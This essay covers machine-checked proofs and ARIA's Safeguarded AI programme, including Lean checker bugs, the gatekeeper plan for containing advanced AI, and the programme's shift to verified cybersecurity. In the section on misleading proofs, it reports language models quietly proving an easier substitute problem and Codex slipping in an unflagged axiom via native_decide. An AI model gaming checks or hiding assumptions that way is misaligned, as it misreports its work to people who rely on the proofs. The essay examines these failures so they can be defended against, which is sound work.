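Some proofs about software have been automatic for years. SMT solvers are programs that settle questions written in a simple logical language. They are predictable enough for Amazon to run them a billion times a day in the security controls of its S3 storage service, according to Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Interactive provers such as Lean can express almost any mathematics, but someone has to supply the proof.

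The vericoding benchmark of September 2025 tested whether models could write a program that provably meets a given formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, which leaves much of the proof to a solver, 44% in Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. The sets of tasks differed, so the scores are only roughly comparable across languages. The Lean figure is almost certainly out of date, since it is nearly a year older than the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Because the benchmark supplied the specifications, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can choose the right property to prove.

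Companies have started to pay for such proofs. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes a tool called Alan. Engineers give it a rule in ordinary language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance". AI then searches for a proof, and HOL4, a checker that uses no AI, confirms every step or rejects the proof. The first paying customer is Curve, a digital currency exchange where depositors put money into shared pools. For one type of pool, Alan has proved that no user can take more than a set limit from the depositors, whatever users do and in whatever order.

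Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to treat people in the same way, as a set of possible behaviours without probabilities. This works for Curve because a pool responds to only a few kinds of command, so the engineers can cover everything a user might do to it. The operator of the upstream dam has more options, such as telephoning the mayor. Curve's depositors can still lose money in ways the proof doesn't cover, for instance if the currencies in the pool fall in price.

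AI can already write large programs without proving them correct. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini reports that 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for about $20,000. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and this one can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor. Building Linux is an impressive test, but it doesn't prove that the compiler is correct. The compiler CakeML, by contrast, has a proof of correctness that extends down to the instructions a computer runs.

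### How an accepted proof can mislead

A checker confirms that a proof follows from its definitions and axioms. Someone who relies on the proof also has to know what these are, and several cases show what happens when they are wrong.

In *MENTA v6*, González (May 2025) announced a Lean proof that a certain condition is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. He said it contained no `sorry`, the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. Minutes later, a reader pointed to a line labelled in the file's comments as a stub, or stand-in, for the zeta function, which the hypothesis is about. A theorem about a stand-in doesn't establish anything about the real function. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns that language models sometimes make a similar substitution, rewriting a problem into something easier and proving that instead.

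For famous theorems, a good defence is to compare the proved statement with a trusted one. A program called comparator did this for the Fermat agents and confirmed that they had proved the statement already in Mathlib. Comparator can't check the definition of a flood in this particular town, because no library contains a correct one to compare it with.

A proof can also assume what it is supposed to show. Suppose that a Lean file defines the dam's plan and its flood risk, and then continues:

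```
axiom river_is_safe : floodRisk plan ≤ 1 / 10000

theorem plan_is_safe : floodRisk plan ≤ 1 / 10000 :=
  river_is_safe
```

Lean accepts the theorem because it treats every axiom as true. Anyone can expose the trick with the command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The Fermat proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

Extra axioms can have a legitimate use in a proof. On 29 November 2026, Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's result to a wider family of zeta functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the extension relies on three openly declared axioms that stand for theorems in the literature. Someone still has to check that each axiom matches the theorem it stands for.

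AI may also add an axiom without pointing it out. In a discussion started by regehr (2026), one user described asking OpenAI's Codex to prove a standard theorem whose proof goes through a list of cases. Codex used `native_decide`, a command that has Lean run compiled code and accept the answer as an axiom. The user then had to trust much more software than Lean's kernel, the small part that checks each step.

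Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code let an invalid proof pass. Lean has a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely high position, the function's logical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole original. A proof that used both results could therefore show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean marked the proof as correct. The proof's reliance on compiled code was visible in its list of axioms, which contained a fourth entry for `native_decide`. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

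Vyper is a programming language for the blockchain Ethereum. In 2021 Charles Cooper, who leads Vyper, accidentally introduced a flaw into its compiler. In July 2023 attackers used the flaw to drain more than $60 million from older pools at Curve and from other projects. A proof about the pools' source code would not have protected them, because the compiler introduced the fault when it translated that code into the code that ran. After the attack Ramana Kumar, who had co-created CakeML, offered to help prove the compiler correct. He and Cooper later founded Sequent, the company that makes Alan.

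### Bugs in the checker

Kumar has also shown that the checker itself can fail. According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. It had no missing steps, but it was false and exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. In an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers say they pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug.

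The usual defence is to run several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This argument is good for accidental errors but weaker if the prover is trying to cheat. According to the release notes in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the checker nanoda didn't have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. The dam's two water-level sensors had the same problem, because the same debris could knock out both.

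AI also helps to find these bugs before anyone misuses them. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol helped to find another kernel bug, which Lean's developers fixed six days before they fixed the one Kumar had exploited. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists fixes for three kernel bugs found by adversarial testing with AI.

A more lasting remedy is to verify the checker. Con-leche and con-ron, two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' statement, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), adds that the checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A proof about a checker still depends on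 another checker, but people can examine one small program thoroughly and then use it for every certificate.

People disagree about how long such defences will hold. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet on whether, within a year, a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI. Kumar's Collatz file does not qualify, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat.

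The checker and the compiler both depend on the hardware, and proofs about software normally assume that the processor does what its manual describes. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory. Correct operating system code could not prevent this by itself, and seL4's developers had to add a workaround for the affected chips.

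For the dam, a bug in the checker is probably the least serious of these problems. Developers can fix a kernel bug within hours and run the old certificates through the new version, but a certificate with the wrong definition of a flood would still pass. The proof also has to be about the program that is running the gates. Ammann lists this among the open problems for her programme, because a regulator who didn't produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

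### What carries over to the river

Once people have fixed a world model and a formula, finding a certificate is a mathematical problem. AI that can prove thousands of lemmas about prime numbers should also be able to search for invariants, Lyapunov functions and supermartingales. Where people now divide the space into hundreds of thousands of cells, a stronger prover might find a shortcut like the one-line certificate for the falling reservoir.

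Better search doesn't help when the claim is false. The first plan for the three-state reservoir exceeds its limit in the worst case, so no prover can find a valid proof that the plan meets it.

The world model doesn't benefit in the same way. Mathlib defines whole numbers completely, so nobody has to take measurements to check the definition. A model of a river does have to be compared with measurements, and the usual checks on a Lean proof would not reveal a bad one. Modellers would normally write the river's equations as definitions, not as axioms. A certificate for the dam could therefore depend on only the three standard axioms, as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does, even if the equations were wrong. The assumption that the real river behaves like the defined one would not appear on the list of axioms.

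A recent proof about physics shows the same division. Yang–Mills theory is a set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the theory is mathematically consistent, in about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared the formal statement with the original problem and approved it about two weeks later, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Physicists already believed that real particles obey the equations, because the theory's predictions agree extremely well with experiments, and the proof adds no further reason to believe it.

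Formal rules describe software less completely than mathematics but more completely than rivers. People invent programming languages and processors, so they can write down the rules, and physical devices rarely break those rules as they did in Meltdown. Ammann's programme could therefore reasonably start with software. The guarantees cover only the computer, however. On the HACMS helicopter, verified software could keep an intruder away from the flight controls, but the theorems about seL4 don't cover physical conditions such as gusts of wind.

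AI may not become as good at modelling rivers as it is at finding proofs. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Another reason for caution is that feedback on river models can be much slower. When an agent makes a mistake in a Lean proof, the checker rejects the proof and the agent can try again straight away. A mistake about how the river behaves in an extreme storm may go unnoticed for decades, because there are no extreme storms to check it against.

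Proofs that are easy to produce can still help the modellers indirectly. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people will have to audit these most carefully. If a new proof takes little effort, hydrologists can ask for hundreds of them, each under slightly different assumptions, and see where the proofs start to fail. The proof in the earlier three-hour storm example assumed that the water rose by at most 0.9 metres an hour. Repeating it with progressively larger storms would show that it still works at 1.06 metres an hour and fails at 1.07. The hydrologists could then check the rainfall records for storms that would raise the water by 1.07 metres an hour or more.

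## The funding calls and how their aims changed

ARIA planned its Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024, before AI could write proofs of that length, and it meant to pay for training AI to find them. The programme has a budget of £59 million. ARIA has offered most of this money through six calls for proposals:

| Call | Date | Sum | What ARIA asked for | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
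| Theory | April 2024 | Up to £3.5m for the first year | Mathematics for a shared language of models, specifications and proofs; 10 to 16 awards expected | 22 projects listed |
| Applications | August 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 teams to prepare uses in areas such as energy and clinical trials | Nine teams funded; second phase dropped |
| Sociotechnical integration | After August 2024 | Not stated in ARIA's summary | Social scientists and lawyers to study who sets the limits and how to govern the technology | Six projects |
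| Platform and interfaces | February 2025 | £14.2m | Three to six teams to turn the theory into software that people can use | Work continues, with a wider scope |
| Machine-learning organisation | June 2025 | £18m | One non-profit to adapt frontier AI for the whole workflow | Cancelled before the main award |
| Cybersecurity | May 2026 | £20m | Three to six teams to build verified software and one to attack it | Eight projects, £22m; still open |

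ARIA funded theory first because, as Dalrymple explained in the 2024 call, most of the plan depended on it. The awards were very uneven. The University of Oxford reports £682,000 for a project on categorical probability, £234,000 for one on certifying AI agents and £85,000 for one on protocols between autonomous processes. An equal split of £3.5 million among 22 projects would have given each about £160,000.

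Dalrymple had planned to fund applications last, but after public feedback he moved them to second, so that people who run real systems could tell the theorists what they needed. The platform teams also had to start by finding out what others wanted. His call for the platform gave them 27 to 30 months, with a decision after 12 months on whether each team should continue.

ARIA wanted the platform to be open source because rivals might one day use it to check certificates from each other's AI systems. It wanted the machine-learning work kept secret, however, because a method for making AI satisfy any specification would also work for harmful specifications. Dalrymple expected such a method to reduce accidents but make deliberate misuse easier. Dalrymple's £18 million call therefore barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly. The host had to be a British non-profit with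 strong security and a board whose only mission was to serve humanity, and it had to raise at least £3.6 million from other funders.

### A bet on cooperation

In the original thesis, Dalrymple aimed to refute three objections: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that provably safe AI would be too expensive to compete, and that nobody would use it anyway. Success was meant to create the scientific consensus needed for an international agreement. Under that agreement, governments and companies would keep superhuman AI inside systems with quantitative guarantees until those systems could defend humanity against rogue AI. They could then use superhuman agents freely.

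For the agreement to hold, Dalrymple estimated that this restricted period would have to last less than 15 years and provide more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. The estimate comes from a simple model in game theory. Suppose two rival powers each choose whether to follow the safe pathway or to race ahead. The numbers below are invented to show how good each result could be for one of them:

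| Game | Both follow | It races, rival follows | Both race | It follows, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | 3 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

In a deadlock, both powers prefer racing to waiting together. In a prisoner's dilemma, they would be better off following the pathway together, but each gains by racing, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, a power that expects its rival to follow the pathway does best by following it too. Cooperation is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone.

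In a later version of his thesis, Dalrymple placed perceptions at the time in the deadlock region. People thought that 30 years of research were needed and that 3% of unconstrained AI's profit could be earned in the meantime. A successful programme was supposed to change the perceived figures to 13 years and 6%, which he placed in the stag hunt region. He hoped the actual figures would be better still, at 10 years and 20%.

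Even a stag hunt can end in a race, because racing is the best response to a rival that races. With the numbers in the table, a power that thinks its rival will follow with probability q expects a payoff of 10q from following and 8q + 4(1 − q) from racing, so it should follow only if q is above two-thirds. Even with a working gatekeeper, each side would therefore have needed to be fairly confident that the other would follow.

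One reader of *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture* doubted that a "95% safety tax" would appeal to anyone. The phrase is a little unfair, because the plan aimed to keep at least 5% of AI's value and the restriction was meant to be temporary. But giving up most of that value for 13 years is a lot to ask, and waiting means giving up more as unconstrained AI becomes more useful.

### November 2025: the competition stops

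Applications for the £18 million were due by 1 October 2025. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before that, and Dalrymple explained why in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), published on 28 November. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, were consistent with this. He now thought commercial models would soon gain many of the abilities the new organisation was supposed to develop.

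Dalrymple had told colleagues that he would probably select no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

Dalrymple was right about proof search. The long proofs of 2026 came from general-purpose models, without help from an ARIA-funded laboratory. But the organisation was also supposed to help experts write world models and to train controllers that are easy to verify, and better proof search does neither. Its board would have decided which methods were safe to release. When the same abilities arrive in commercial models, the developers of those models make that decision.

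The organisation was also due to take over maintenance of the platform's code in 2027. The list of open questions in Ammann's 2026 thesis still includes who will maintain the open-source tools after the programme ends.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools and widened their purpose. The tools were originally mainly for controllers of physical systems, but would now also cover software, hardware, groups of AI agents and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used dedicated wires now run over the internet. He also hoped that AI companies would use the tools to train their models, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests.

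### May 2026: a new thesis

ARIA next dropped the second phase of the applications work, on which it had planned to spend just over £8 million. After a preparatory first phase, the second was meant to use AI with guarantees in physical systems. On its programme page, ARIA gives a different reason for this decision. The second phase was supposed to demonstrate a way of offering AI to the public that was much safer than a general-purpose chat service. This would have reduced the overall danger only if developers kept high-risk AI off the open market, and ARIA concluded that they had not.

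This is a good argument about catastrophic risk, because a gatekeeper in front of one model doesn't protect the public if anyone can buy access to another, dangerous model. It is a weaker argument about a dam, whose operators would still benefit from a guarantee on their own AI.

Dalrymple then became an adviser to the programme, and Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, became its director. In her thesis of May 2026, she sets aside the stag hunt for now because she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. A verified firewall, for example, protects a power company even if every rival races ahead, but it doesn't restrain a rival's AI.

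Ammann would consider the programme a narrow success if it produced convincing demonstrations on important systems, along with the tools used to make those demonstrations. She expects the most consequential applications to come from other people after the programme ends in late 2027. She also admits that how much work AI can take over still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is, a dependence the original design tried to minimise. ARIA will therefore keep asking whether frontier models are likely to remain steerable through 2030.

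### The cybersecurity call

ARIA's cybersecurity call starts from the observation that a defender has to secure every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one. ARIA attributes the attacker's advantage to how people write software. Network attacks work by making code do something its designers didn't intend. If a proof shows that the code always follows its specification, attackers can't exploit it in this way.

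Each building team, or "blue team", can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million to produce software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. AI has to be central to the work. ARIA expects most teams to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week sprint. A sprint has three stages:

1. For six weeks, the team builds and verifies a component.
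2. For one week, a central "red team", which has been able to watch the work throughout, tries to break it.
3. For one week, the team studies the red team's report and agrees a new target with ARIA.

One suggested target for verification is the software that manages a private network built with WireGuard, a widely used tool for encrypted connections. Suppose a laptop is stolen and the company revokes its access. A proof would have to show that the laptop can no longer get information about other machines or reach them, and that this stays true as the network changes. But the proof would assume that each device's identity is correct. If the company had issued valid credentials to an impostor, the impostor would get in and the theorem would still hold.

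ARIA funds a red team as well as proofs because of gaps like this. It budgeted £2 million to £3 million for the red team and doesn't let the same organisation work on both the red team and the proofs. It also requires every specification and proof to be public, so that outsiders can look for such gaps.

ARIA values a full solution at a trillion pounds a year or more. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime cost the world £5 trillion in 2020, and attributes 30–40% of that cost to attacks that work purely through code. Preventing those attacks would save £1.5–2 trillion a year, but only if verified software replaced all the world's vulnerable software. By ARIA's estimate, the other 60–70% involves routes such as phishing or a compromised supplier, which these proofs don't cover. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, in which ARIA explains the call to a wider audience, compares the possible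 effort with the effort to fix the Y2K bug.

By November 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, slightly more than it had first offered. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If the first teams started on 1 September as planned, they finished their first sprint in late October. ARIA has announced the projects' aims but has not yet reported how well their software withstood attack.

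New blue teams can still apply. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity*, the latest cut-off was 31 October 2026, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA originally planned to review applications about once a month. According to its funding page, it now reviews them quarterly and may make no awards in some rounds. All projects must end by November 2027, so a team that started on time can fit in at most eight sprints, and a team that joins in early 2027 will have time for about five.

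The published sums now exceed the programme's £59 million budget. Theory, applications, the platform, the £18 million moved to tools and the cybersecurity projects add up to £63.1 million, not counting the sociotechnical work. Some of these sums must therefore overlap, remain partly unspent or come on top of the budget.

### The missing reference definition

The theory projects were supposed to lead to one document, about as long as a doctoral dissertation, that defined the shared language for the other teams to build on. A single lead author would write it in a second phase, for which ARIA estimated a budget of £1.9 million. Under the timetable in the June 2025 call, the theorists would hand over a full specification in September 2026, giving the platform teams about a year to implement it.

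In May 2026 Ammann still described the reference definition as something the programme aimed to deliver. ARIA's *Funded projects* called it the "intended output" in September, the month it was due, and in November there was no announcement of it on the programme page. ARIA may have shared drafts with its teams, but outsiders can't yet judge whether the separate theories fit together. Getting them to fit together was the main reason to fund so many in one programme.

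ARIA's list of theory projects has 22 entries, covering subjects from Petri nets to the philosophy of category theory. *Funded projects* marks seven of them as closed:

- Ohad Kammar's project on a core representation for safeguarded AI
- Fabio Zanasi's on string diagrams for probabilistic processes
- Vanessa Kosoy's on learning theory and AI safety
- Nobuko Yoshida's on protocols for autonomous processes
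- Jade Master and Zans Mihejevs's on programming with categories
- Alexandra Silva's on automated reasoning about randomised distributed systems
- Stefano Gogioso's on verifying neural networks with tensor methods

At least 11 other projects are active, including Sam Staton's on categorical probability, Mirco Giacobbe's on supermartingale certificates, Alessandro Abate's on certifying AI agents, and separate projects on systems theory by David Jaz Myers and Matteo Capucci.

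ARIA planned the first phase to last only until September 2025, so a closed project hasn't necessarily failed. Zanasi and Kosoy have both published substantial results on imprecise probability. Kammar's project is the most interesting closure, because a core representation sounds very close to what the reference definition was meant to provide.

### Would anyone use it?

The premise was that organisations would choose AI with guarantees even though ordinary AI is easier to obtain. Dalrymple's applications call set the ambitious goal that, by 2028, an operator of a critical physical system would be using such AI in daily operations, in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Candidate fields included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials, telephone networks and water systems.

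Nine teams started work, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Split equally, the £5.4 million would have given each team £600,000. The teams had 12 to 15 months to learn what customers needed, write models and specifications by hand, collect data and find a believable route to deployment. They also had to prepare a series of test problems for the theorists, ranging from easy to hard.

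ARIA's programme page features one team, SAILS, which is led by the start-up HASH and works on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and identified the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

This is good preparation, but it is little evidence of adoption. A supply-chain manager may happily talk about drug shortages for an hour and still not pay for a certificate or accept the larger stocks that a cautious plan might require. A test of the premise would require a company to choose between a certified planner and a cheaper, uncertified one. ARIA hasn't reported such a choice from any of the nine teams, and the first phase didn't require one. The second phase would have been the real test, so the premise remains unproven.

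The cybersecurity projects are an easier test of adoption, because a company can install a verified firewall and go on using ordinary AI everywhere else. To encourage adoption, ARIA can reassign the commercial rights or require a team to release its code if the team has taken no steps towards deploying or selling its software within a year of finishing. A widely used firewall would show that organisations want verified software, as the currency exchange Curve already does, but not that they would let a gatekeeper overrule their AI.

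### Other public money

DARPA funded such proofs before ARIA did, through its HACMS programme. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. But ARIA decided to stop the machine-learning competition before she took over, and Dalrymple attributes that decision to the progress of AI.

ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports that the project has £27 million for about 60 research projects, with OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic among its other backers. The project aims for advanced AI that is safe, secure and acts as intended. This is much broader than a machine-checked guarantee, so the £27 million shouldn't be counted as funding for proofs.

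### A retreat or a sensible order?

In August 2024 Dalrymple left verified software out of the applications call, although he thought it well suited to a simple gatekeeper. He excluded it because AI researchers already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA exists to change people's minds about what is possible. In May 2026 verified software became the programme's first application.

The shift to cybersecurity is clearly a retreat in one respect. A proof that a firewall blocks unauthorised traffic needs no model of rainfall or of an upstream operator, and usually no probabilities. The cybersecurity projects could all succeed without showing whether people can build a set of models that includes the true model of a river, or write down what counts as harm to a town.

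The programme had already relaxed what it counted as a guarantee before the competition stopped. In the later version of his thesis, Dalrymple accepted not only strict bounds but also estimates that become correct only in the limit. Ammann now suggests that for scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics, it may be necessary to verify consistency instead of correctness. That would be useful to scientists, but a consistent model can still make wrong predictions, such as underestimating a flood.

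There is a strong case for starting with software, because its rules are known, attacks give quick feedback, and AI has made attackers more dangerous. In the call, ARIA cites an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The aim is more ambitious than it was for verified software in 2024, because ARIA wants to know whether a few people using AI can verify production systems in weeks.

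Ammann's plan still covers physical systems. She wants the theory to progress from exact probabilities to imprecise ones, and she lists energy, medical devices and water operations among the later applications. If the work followed that order, proofs about firewalls would be a first step towards proofs about dams.

The order makes sense, but ARIA will probably run out of time before it reaches the part that made the programme unusual. Ammann is considering another applications call in 2027, but the programme ends that December, and the earlier teams needed at least a year just to prepare.

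ARIA might have been able to do both. The cancelled second phase would have supported two to four teams with just over £8 million, or roughly £2 million to £4 million each, which is about the price of one blue team. ARIA said it was considering extensions for a few application teams that had made exceptional progress. Even one pilot on a real grid or supply chain would test the adoption premise more directly than another firewall.
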